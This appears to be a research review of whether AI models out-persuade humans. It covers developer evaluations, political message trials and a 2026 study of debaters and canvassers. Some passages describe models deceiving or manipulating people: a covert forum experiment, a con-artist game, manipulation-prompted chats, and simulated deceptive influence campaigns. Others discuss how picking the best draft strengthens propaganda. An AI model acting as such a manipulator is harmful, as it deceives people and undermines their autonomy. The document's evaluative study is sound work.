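The model beats four of the five human replies in both rows, so its percentile is the same in each. But all the replies in the first row are about equally good, and few readers would notice the difference. The model's lead in the second row is ten times as large.

OpenAI gave no average grades, so it isn't clear which row is closer to the truth. If the grades followed bell curves of equal width, 80–90% would mean that the average model reply was 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations above the average human one. That lead is large compared with how much replies vary, but this variation might have little effect on anyone's opinion. Many pairs must also tie on a five-point scale, and OpenAI doesn't describe how it counted ties.

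OpenAI's summary described o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive" to human-written text on the same topics, which understates these results, because a model that wins 80–90% of comparisons is well ahead of the typical human reply. OpenAI reserved "clear superhuman performance" for models above the 95th percentile. That is an odd use of "superhuman", since a model just above that threshold would still lose to some ordinary forum users.

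In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) contrasts OpenAI's result with a covert experiment on the forum itself, in which accounts using GPT-4o reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's is based on outside evaluators' grades and the experiment's is based on success with actual posters.

As OpenAI described them, its other three persuasion tests for o1 involved no human persuaders. In one, people chose between political messages written by different OpenAI models. A version of o1 without safety measures won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the finished o1 refused the task. The other two tests were games between models. In MakeMePay, for example, a model playing a con artist tried to get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. The finished o1 got a payment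 in 27% of conversations but collected only 4% of the available money. These games measure how one model responds to another, which may be a poor guide to how people respond.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its process for tracking severe risks from its models, listed persuasion as one of four risk categories. OpenAI still used human evaluators to test persuasion for its January 2025 model, o3-mini, but removed the category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, by restricting political campaigning and by investigating misuse. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates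 its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

A critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision was a mistake and questioned whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside the company defended it, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than risks such as chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing and pointed to the company's former threshold for "critical" risk, which described content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model that could produce such content would clearly be capable of severe harm. But the problems with the Reddit percentile support the safety researcher's point that persuasion is hard to measure.

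Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's list of risks, partly because of regulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. None of the seven main safety points in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concerns persuasion.

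Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a new warning threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically in high-stakes settings (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company assessed Gemini 3 Pro for this risk in November 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail and reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

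Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read information cards. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in another they left the method open but told it not to deceive. Participants then rated their belief again and decided whether to commit to an action and to put money behind it.

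This is a much better test of persuasion than grading Reddit replies, because it measures the beliefs and behavior of the people the model is meant to influence. But the comparison group read cards that were one-sided, like the model's arguments. Any advantage for the model is therefore only what the conversation added beyond reading one-sided information, which may be less than the conversation's total effect.

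Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change beliefs and behavior, and that the effects differed by topic and country. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a developer that only counts these techniques in transcripts could misjudge a model's influence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a test in which the model runs a deceptive campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media, rather than writing a 250-word argument. The model has to open accounts, post, track the results and cope with bans. In one scenario it tries to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. To reach the higher of two risk tiers, a model must be able to run such an operation from start to finish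 with less than 10% human oversight, build trust with its targets and manipulate their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

In July 2026, a version of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards scored well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. By September, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for the higher tier on a test that used the same method. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning it was so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models.

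The second, serious reason is that models may be poor substitutes for people. In 2024, Durmus and colleagues tried using models in place of the people being persuaded and found that the models' scores correlated poorly with human judgments. They suspected that models favored their own arguments or agreed too readily. Today's models may be better at this, but a campaign's success with simulated users still isn't direct evidence that it persuades people.

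Neither Google DeepMind's studies nor Anthropic's simulation has a human baseline. The companies want to know whether a model could do serious harm, and a model doesn't have to be more persuasive than a person to be dangerous. Their recent tests therefore provide little evidence about whether models persuade as well as humans.

### Incentives and outside checks

Developers have a reason to make their models look as persuasive as people, because this attracts customers and investors. They also have a reason to make them look safe, because a high risk rating can delay a release or require costly safeguards. A finding that a model matches human persuasiveness but doesn't exceed it serves both interests. This doesn't show that anyone adjusted the results, but the researchers' choices of topics, prompts and thresholds are worth checking.

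Anthropic's 2024 study is the easier of the two comparisons with humans to check, because the researchers released the claims, arguments and scores. Anyone can reanalyze the results without the deceptive prompt or run the equivalence test that the study lacks. The researchers also reported that the human texts scored highest, a result that a company trying to advertise its model might have played down. OpenAI published the procedure and a range of percentiles for its Reddit test, but not the replies, grades or scoring rubric. Outsiders can't calculate the average difference, so the result deserves less weight. Google DeepMind has published its protocols and other study materials, so other researchers can repeat its experiments on different models.

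Outside researchers can also test released models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, examined whether models would try to persuade people of harmful things. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all requests, including ones about mass murder. These results show how willing the models were to attempt persuasion, not how good they were at it. Outside researchers generally need the developer to give them access to a version without safeguards to find out how persuasive a model would be without them.

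## Large trials of single political messages

Four academic trials published in 2024 and 2025 also compared static political messages written by models and by people, using divisive issues that Anthropic had avoided, such as gun control and deportation. The models' messages did slightly worse in one trial, about as well in two, and better in the fourth, even though professional political consultants wrote the human messages in that trial. None of the four tested a model released after spring 2024.

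### How many readers a trial needs

A short political text usually moves people by a few points on a 0–100 scale, so two competent texts may differ by a point or less. The standard formula for the sample needed to detect a difference is:

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Their sum squared is 7.84. SD is the standard deviation of people's ratings, which is about 30 points on an issue that splits opinion, and its square is 900. To detect a 1-point difference, a trial therefore needs 2 × 7.84 × 900, or about 14,000 readers per group and 28,000 in all. A trial with 500 readers per group would reliably detect only differences of more than 5 points, and the whole effect of many political messages is smaller than that.

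Most of that spread exists before anyone reads a message, because people already disagree. Researchers can remove much of it by asking for people's views beforehand and adjusting for the answers. If the ratings before and after have a correlation of r, the adjustment leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19%, so a trial needs about 2,700 readers per group instead of 14,000.

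The reduction in sample size can be even larger. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) measured people's support for a policy before and after they read a message. The confidence intervals imply that, after adjusting for initial support, the standard deviation was about 10 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 1,600 readers per group, a ninth of the original number.

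Researchers can also have each person read several texts. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), each of 7,996 readers rated five political propositions before and after reading a paragraph for each. Two paragraphs were human-written, two were AI-assisted and one was an off-topic control. This gives about 16,000 readings of each persuasive type. Because each person read both types, differences in how easily people are swayed affect the comparison less.

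Adding readers to a trial doesn't reduce the error that comes from which texts happen to be chosen. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 720 messages from 24 models. They estimated that, after allowing for the model and the issue, the messages' true effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If human texts vary as much, a trial with ten texts from each side would measure the difference between them with a margin of error of about 3 points, even with unlimited readers.

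### GPT-3 against ordinary writers

Bai and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022. The third, with 1,610 people, had no human-written texts. In the first two, about half the participants read either a human text or an unselected model text, so the comparison between models and humans includes only about 1,600 people.

GPT-3 wrote 50 messages in favor of a total smoking ban in public places, and GPT-3.5 wrote 50 in favor of an assault weapons ban. Fifty people recruited online wrote on each topic from the same instructions, and the most persuasive earned a $100 bonus. All of them already supported the policy they wrote about, whereas many of the people in the GPT-4 debates had to argue for a position they didn't hold. The control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

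On smoking, GPT-3's messages moved readers 3.62 percentage points more than the control text did, and the human messages moved them 3.36 points more. On assault weapons, the figures were 1.81 for GPT-3.5 and 2.35 for the human messages. Neither difference between model and human was significant. About 94% of the people who read a model's text on assault weapons thought a human had written it, so attitudes to AI are unlikely to have affected the result much.

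Bai and colleagues describe messages written by humans and by models as similarly effective. Combining their two comparisons gives the humans a lead of about 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 points behind to 1.3 ahead. That interval is wide relative to the effect of the human messages, which moved people by about 2.7 points on average. The data are therefore consistent with the human writers having been nearly twice as persuasive as the models, or somewhat less persuasive.

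The researchers also report Bayes factors of more than 20 in favor of no difference. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data, so it depends on how large a difference the rival hypothesis predicted. If the rival predicted a gap of 10 points, an observed gap of half a point would be strong evidence against it, but weak evidence about whether the true gap is 0 or 1. An equivalence test with a margin of, say, half a point would have been more useful, but this study was too small to pass one.

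### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Lay writers are a convenient human baseline, but few influence campaigns use them. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably by Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style, and GPT-3 wrote three versions.

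In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read two articles and said whether they agreed with a statement of each article's main point. Their answers on the four topics they had not read about served as the control. The table shows the share who agreed, which is not comparable with a shift on a 0–100 scale.

| What people read | Share who agreed | Rise over control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% | |
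| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3, with prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

These effects are very large for a single text, probably because many of the statements were factual claims that readers hadn't come across. One was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. People accept unfamiliar claims more readily than they change their minds about gun control.

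Without human help, GPT-3's articles had about five-sixths of the original propaganda's effect. After a person removed two of the 18 articles, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and Goldstein and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 was then as persuasive as the original. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the remaining gap of 1.8 points could well be real. But the gap is small, and the person only had to check whether each article made its point.

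The propagandists' articles were also fairly easy to match. They contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. But real campaigns had published them, so a model's ability to match them is directly relevant to the risk of misuse.

*Generative propaganda*, a later study, examined a real campaign that had started using AI. It used a survey experiment to compare articles published on DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site, before and after the change. To keep the subject constant, it included only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. According to Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the site produced much more after adopting AI, with no drop in perceived credibility or persuasiveness. More articles of the same quality would be a considerable gain for a propagandist.

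### GPT-4 against political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight consultants who had worked on political messaging, the most qualified writers in any of the four trials. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, three for each side of three polarized issues. In late 2023, 4,955 Americans, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, read messages by GPT-4, messages by the consultants, or nothing.

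GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 percentage points when arguing for the issue statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. Both differences were statistically significant, although the researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

| Position argued | Usual political side | GPT-4's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| US elections are rigged | Right | 4.1 |
| Deportations are a good solution | Right | 3.4 |
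| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | Right | 6.3 |
| US elections are not rigged | Left | 0.9 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | Left | −0.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | Left | 1.5 |

GPT-4 led the consultants by an average of 4.6 points on right-leaning messages and 0.8 points on left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so there is no obvious sign that they made less effort, but Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the consultants may have been worse at arguing against their own beliefs. Republican consultants might have matched GPT-4 on the right-leaning messages.

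The trial therefore gives good evidence that GPT-4 could argue both sides better than a group of Democratic consultants could. On the left-leaning messages, which matched the consultants' own politics, GPT-4 roughly tied with them. Its advantage would help someone who wants propaganda for every audience, but not a party, which can hire writers who agree with it.

Even that tie is imprecise, because it compares nine texts by consultants with a similar number by GPT-4. If the texts varied in persuasiveness as much as those in the trial of 24 models, the chance choice of texts alone would give a margin of error of about 3 points. GPT-4 could have been anywhere from a couple of points less persuasive than the consultants on these messages to 4 points more persuasive. The larger lead on right-leaning messages is harder to explain by chance.

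### A low ceiling for short texts

A tie between a model and a person could mean they are equally skilled, or that skill makes little difference in a short text. A schoolchild and a professional editor might both get full marks on a spelling test with only easy words.

The 24-model trial supports the second explanation. An early version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. In April and May of that year, 25,982 Americans gave their view on one of ten policy issues, most of them right after reading a text of about 200 words written by a model. The models ranged from 70 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to at least 300 billion for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose exact sizes are unknown.

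A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank quickly. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that is far weaker at most other tasks. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted several curves to the results. Under the best-fitting one, a model with 3 trillion parameters would move readers less than 1 point more than a model with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more.

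The researchers then looked for features that could explain why larger models did better. Message length, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language did not predict persuasiveness. The only feature that predicted it was whether a model's texts were legible, stayed on topic and argued the correct side. The best models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they could not improve on it. This analysis was exploratory, and the score may stand in for some other ability the researchers didn't measure.

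Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, also found that tailoring a message to the reader adds little or nothing. In the consultant trial, messages that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the reader's own party did about 1.2 points better than its ordinary messages when arguing for the issue statements and 1.3 points worse when arguing against them, but neither difference was significant. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, readers thought the models' texts came from more logical and less angry writers, and the human texts from better storytellers, yet both kinds of text had similar effects.

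If Qwen1.5-7B and Claude 3 Opus score nearly the same on this test, a much better persuader might also score about the same, so a tie between Claude 3 Opus and a human writer is weak evidence that the two are equally skilled at persuasion.

Only 5% of the trial's participants, about 1,300 people, read a human-written text, and there was only one such text for each of the ten issues. No model was significantly more persuasive than these texts, but the comparison is imprecise. The researchers did not ask for people's views beforehand, so they could adjust only for party, ideology and political knowledge. The margin of error on the difference between the human texts and Claude 3 Opus is roughly 3 points either way, allowing for variation among both readers and texts.

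The human texts also had an advantage, because researchers had written them for an earlier experiment that found them persuasive, while the models' texts had not been tested before the trial.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling at about 12 points for ordinary models and note that training a model specifically to persuade could raise it. The ceiling also isn't a hard limit on how persuasive a 200-word message can be. The standard deviation between texts was 3.4 points, so some did much better than average, although part of that spread came from small models that wrote badly or drifted off topic. Perhaps both models and people can occasionally write an excellent message, but neither can do so reliably.

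Testing models and humans in a format with more room for skill would help show whether they are equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI out-persuaded human experts in conversation, which is evidence against equal skill. However, the models in that study were also much newer than those in the single-message trials, so the format may not be the only reason for the AI's advantage. Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to a static message or a conversation with a model, but they included no human persuaders, so they can't show whether human persuaders would gain as much from conversation as models do.

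### Picking the best draft

All the ties above compare average texts, but a campaign would have a model write many drafts and send out the best one. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, picking the best draft adds about 3 points with three drafts and 5 with ten, which is as large as the total effect of many messages.

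The campaign gets the whole gain only if it can tell which draft is best, and people are not very good at this. Bai and colleagues had 300 people each read five of the model's messages and choose the one most likely to persuade. The chosen messages did 0.94 points better than unselected ones, with an interval from −0.01 to 1.88. If those messages varied by 3.4 points, always choosing the best of the five would have gained about 4 points. The chosen messages were also not significantly more persuasive than the human ones.

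Testing drafts on readers works better. Goldstein and colleagues picked the GPT-3 article that had done best on each topic, and these articles reached 52.7% agreement, against 47.4% for the original propaganda. Part of that lead is luck, because they used the same data to choose the articles and to measure agreement. A new group of readers would probably have shown a smaller lead. If readers were spread evenly over the 42 articles in the study, about 390 people read each one. With samples of that size, the best of three equally good articles would look about 2 points better than it is.

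GPT-3 also had three attempts on each topic, while the propagandists had one. With three attempts each, the propagandists might have regained the lead, so the 52.7% is unfair to them as a measure of skill. It is still a more realistic guide than the average to what a campaign could do, because a model's extra drafts cost almost nothing, unlike a consultant's. A campaign could also afford to test the drafts. By the formula above, it would need only about 140 readers per draft to detect a difference of 3.4 points if it asked for their views beforehand.

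### Newer models

The models in these trials are several generations old. Goldstein and colleagues used the original GPT-3, and Bai and colleagues used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The consultants competed against GPT-4, and the newest models in the 24-model trial were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In November 2023, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write new messages about the smoking ban. They expected similar effects because the language was much like GPT-3's, but they did not test the messages on readers.

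More recent comparisons mostly test conversations rather than single messages. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. One experiment compared four of the models with a human baseline, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. Talking to one of these models raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for the video.

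That lead doesn't show that a 2025 model writes a better short message than a person, because the chatbot could answer objections and use more words. It wrote 614 words in the median conversation, while a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 in a similar setting found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may well have become more persuasive in conversation.

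The curve from the 24-model trial is the best available guide to how today's models would perform with static messages. It predicts a gain of about a point from greater size, but it can't predict the effect of newer training methods. A direct test would need about 1,600 readers per group to detect a 1-point lead, and enough texts from both models and humans that the result didn't depend on a few good ones.

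## How skilled and motivated the human persuaders were

How well a model compares with human persuaders depends partly on how skilled and motivated those people were. Suppose persuaders who try hard move their partners by 10 percentage points, but two in five of the persuaders in a study don't try and have no effect. The human average is then 6 points, so a model that moves people by 8 points beats the average by 2, even though everyone who tried did better than the model.

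Persuaders are likely to make little effort when they earn the same whether or not they succeed. Having to defend a position they reject can also make people less persuasive, which may be why the Democratic consultants in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues lost to GPT-4 mainly on right-leaning messages. People who learn about a topic such as state pensions minutes beforehand have to argue from memory, while a model can draw on whatever its training data contained about it. Signing up on a survey website also doesn't show that someone is able to change people's minds. A study with all these problems could find that a mediocre model beats humans by a large margin.

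### Earlier contests with debaters

Competitive debaters are an obvious choice for a stronger baseline, but for a while AI systems could not match them. Slonim and colleagues described IBM's Project Debater, a system for spoken debates, in *Nature* in 2021. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it did not match professional debaters.

Three years later, a system called Agent4Debate, in which several language-model agents work together on a case, matched or outperformed ten human debaters. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) reports this from Elo rankings, which rate competitors by whom they beat, using verdicts from human judges and an automated one. But only 30 of the debates were between the system and a person. The humans also spoke their arguments, and the software that transcribed them made mistakes and kept verbal tics, which may be why the automated judge gave the humans their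 lowest marks for language.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison than most earlier studies, which they say relied on single-turn exchanges, weak human baselines or both. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates of six turns each. Five raters read and judged an anonymised version of each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time, with a margin of error between 4 and 10 percentage points, depending on how often the raters agreed. It ranked sixth of the 21 debaters for average quality. It generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on most matters of substance, such as evidence and originality.

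In these contests, someone outside the debate judged who had argued better. Hackenburg and colleagues instead measured whether the person being persuaded changed their mind. They compared the AI with increasingly capable human persuaders.

### How the 2026 study worked

The researchers ran four preregistered studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees in total. Study 1 pitted AI against laypeople and elite debaters. In Study 2 many of the debaters came back after coaching, and in Study 3 the opponents were professional canvassers. (Study 4 measured charitable donations, and the AI beat canvassers there too.)

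The experiment's website opened for four hours a day, and human and AI persuaders were available during the same hours. When a persuadee arrived, software assigned them at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control chat, and then looked for a free partner. A model was always free, but a person might be busy, so persuadees in the human group waited longer and more often went without a partner. This could have left the human group with unusually patient people, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that neither the waiting nor the failed matches changed the AI's lead.

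About 5% of matched persuadees dropped out before the final rating, and in Studies 1 and 2 fewer did so after talking to an AI than after talking to a human. To see whether this difference could explain the AI's advantage, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, a worst-case adjustment that removes the extra people who stayed in the AI group, assuming they were the ones most favorable to the AI. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans after this adjustment.

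Each persuadee discussed one of ten British policy stances, such as keeping the monarchy, returning the Parthenon Marbles, legalising assisted dying or banning social media for under-16s. The wording of each stance included its main drawback, so persuadees saw a counterargument before anyone tried to persuade them. For example, one stance was that the UK should raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late 60s. Persuadees rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

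The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The two sides took strict turns, and the conversation ended if either went quiet for four minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text from a chatbot. Human persuaders also couldn't start typing until their partner had replied, so they had to compose every message on the spot.

Each study drew a different selection of AI persuaders from six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20. In the attitude studies, all the models were prompted to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments by some of the same researchers. The AI's result is an average over these models. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders, so a contest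 between the best model and the best humans would probably have been more one-sided.

### Who the humans were

The weakest baseline was 132 random laypeople from Prolific, the website that also supplied the persuadees. These laypeople, who were much like the human persuaders in most earlier experiments, moved people by 4.7 percentage points relative to the control group.

The next group, the "selected laypeople", were the 87 people who got through a four-round persuasion tournament that began with 1,154. They learned whether they had advanced but not how persuasive they had been. In Study 1 they moved people by 7.2 points, 50% more than the random laypeople did. Part of that advantage may come from practice and prize money rather than talent. Still, the result shows that human persuaders in a chat differ meaningfully in how persuasive they are. By contrast, even very unequal models had scored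 about the same with single 200-word messages.

The 56 elite debaters had competed at world-championship level. They chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win bonuses of £1,000. Before the study, each spent about an hour and a half practising, in around five conversations with real persuadees. The practice let them get used to the website and to how Prolific participants respond, but they got no feedback on their persuasiveness.

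The world-class debaters moved people by 8.3 points, only 1.1 more than the tournament winners. The small difference is perhaps unsurprising. Competitive debaters practice speaking to judges, who must pick a winner, but someone reading a good argument can keep the same opinion.

For Study 2, 43 of the debaters returned and received a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with the AI, read its prompt, and reread their own conversations from Study 1, each labelled with how far it had moved the persuadee. At any point in those conversations, they could see what the AI would have written instead. After this, they moved people by 9.7 points, the best human result in the study.

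The 19 professional canvassers in Study 3 came from a British fundraising firm and had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They earned £140 an hour, while the persuadees earned about £12, and they received the issues seven days ahead. They also competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners. Their effect was 6.9 points (95% interval 5.4 to 8.5), about the same as the selected laypeople's and probably smaller than the coached debaters'. Their experience was in getting people to support a cause, which may not help much with typing arguments about issues such as the monarchy.

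### What a better baseline does to the AI's lead

The last column of the table gives the AI's effect divided by the humans'. For example, for random laypeople, the AI's effect is 4.7 + 8.2 = 12.9 points, about 2.7 times the humans' 4.7.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect over control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | AI's effect ÷ humans' effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
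| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Replacing random laypeople with coached debaters halves the AI's lead but doesn't reverse it. The AI was nearly three times as persuasive as the laypeople and about 40% more persuasive than the coached debaters. If the researchers had tested only one group, they could accurately have reported that group's figure as the AI's advantage over humans.

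The table can also help interpret older studies that used ordinary participants. Elite debaters did 3.6 points better than random laypeople (8.3 − 4.7), so a model that led laypeople by less than that would probably have lost to the debaters. Personalized GPT-4's lead over Prolific participants in the 2023–24 debates was equivalent to about 9 points on a 0–100 scale, but the interval extended down to 3, so that lead is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have beaten skilled debaters. The 2026 models led laypeople by enough that they also led the elite debaters.

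The 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters comes from pooling AI conversations from more than one study. When Hackenburg and colleagues used only the AI conversations from Study 1, which took place alongside the debaters' own, the lead was 6.0 points and the ratio was about 1.7 rather than 1.6.

The choice of starting gap matters more for judging the coaching. The coached debaters trailed by 4.1 points in Study 2. If they had started 6.0 points behind, coaching closed about a third of the gap, but if they had started 4.6 behind, it closed only about a tenth. Either figure could overstate or understate the tool's effect, because debaters weren't randomly assigned to coaching. The 43 who returned may have been keener or more successful than the 13 who didn't, and they had a whole study's worth of extra practice. The mix of models also differed between studies. Even after seeing the AI's prompt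 and its preferred reply to their own past opponents, the coached debaters still did worse than the AI.

### Whether any individual beat the AI

Some people could be more persuasive than the AI even if the average person is not, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in Studies 1 and 2. None of the 318 estimates (132 + 87 + 56 + 43, counting returning debaters twice) was higher than the AI's.

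This is good evidence that few people can beat the AI in this setting, but not that nobody can. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group, or about 18 per elite debater and 8 per random layperson. If the results of single conversations had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 18 would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. With that much noise, around five of the 56 debaters would have beaten the AI by chance alone.

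That nobody did suggests that the estimates come from the "persuader" term in the regression, which deliberately guards against such luck. It pulls each person's result toward the average of their group, and pulls harder when there are fewer conversations to go on. The share of a person's apparent advantage that remains is:

share kept = V ÷ (V + S² ÷ n)

Each debater's estimate keeps a share V/(V + S²/n) of the debater's observed difference from the group's average, where V is the variance of the debaters' true effects, S is the standard deviation of single conversations and n is the number of conversations per debater. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, V is 4 and the share is 4/(4 + 225/18), or 0.24. A debater whose conversations went 10 points better than the average would then get an estimate only 2.4 points above it, still well below the AI's.

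The standard deviation of 2 points among laypeople is a guess, but the tournament gives some support for it. The winners did 2.5 points better than random laypeople, and the top 7.5% of a bell curve average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the tournament had picked out exactly the best people, and practice had added nothing, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points. The selection can't have been exact after four rounds of conversation, so the true figure could well be higher.

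With a standard deviation of 2 points, the AI's 4.6-point lead puts it 2.3 standard deviations above the average elite debater. About one elite debater in 90 would be at least that good. A study with 56 of them could easily miss such a person, either because the group didn't include one or because the regression made one look closer to average.

### Which features of the design helped which side

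Several design choices favored the humans. The debaters could pick issues they knew well, while the AI argued whichever issue came up. Debaters and canvassers had time to prepare and a strong financial incentive to do well. Persuaders often held several conversations in a row, but their results didn't get worse as they went on, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the AI's lead.

The AI started Study 1 with an advantage because its prompt gave it a strategy that researchers had already tested on tens of thousands of people. In that earlier testing, the strategy beat a basic instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points. If the same difference held in this study, an AI with the basic instruction would have led the elite debaters by about 2.3 points in the pooled analysis instead of 4.6. This estimate is rough because the models were different. The coached debaters are a more direct test because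 they had read the prompt and could copy the strategy, and they still lost to the AI by 4.1 points.

Coached debaters tied with the AI when the researchers held it to human speed and message length, so knowing the strategy is not much use to someone who can't type fast enough to carry it out. The ban on pasting is therefore a serious limitation. Hackenburg and colleagues needed it to keep chatbot text out of the human conversations, but they acknowledge that it may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. A campaign volunteer with a file of good paragraphs on each issue would be a realistic opponent for an AI, and possibly a much stronger one than the canvassers in Study 3, but the study had no such group.

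The people being persuaded were also talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. A text from a brother or a family doctor could be more persuasive than a longer, better-informed one from a stranger.

Restricting everyone to text took away most of what debaters and canvassers normally rely on, such as voice, timing and physical presence. It is hard to say how much less persuasive this made them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Those findings make a large loss less likely, but they concern the average effect of a medium, and people who have spent years learning to persuade in speech might lose more than average when they have to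 type.

The researchers have published enough data for others to reproduce all their results, but only 24 example transcripts, so outsiders can't read through the rest of the conversations to judge how hard the human persuaders tried. A policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, prevents the researchers from sharing the other transcripts, which often contain personal information and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

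### A narrower title

The first version of the paper, from June 2026, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The November revision is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The closing passage changed in a similar way, from describing the opponents as the "most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit" to calling them "the expert humans we tested".

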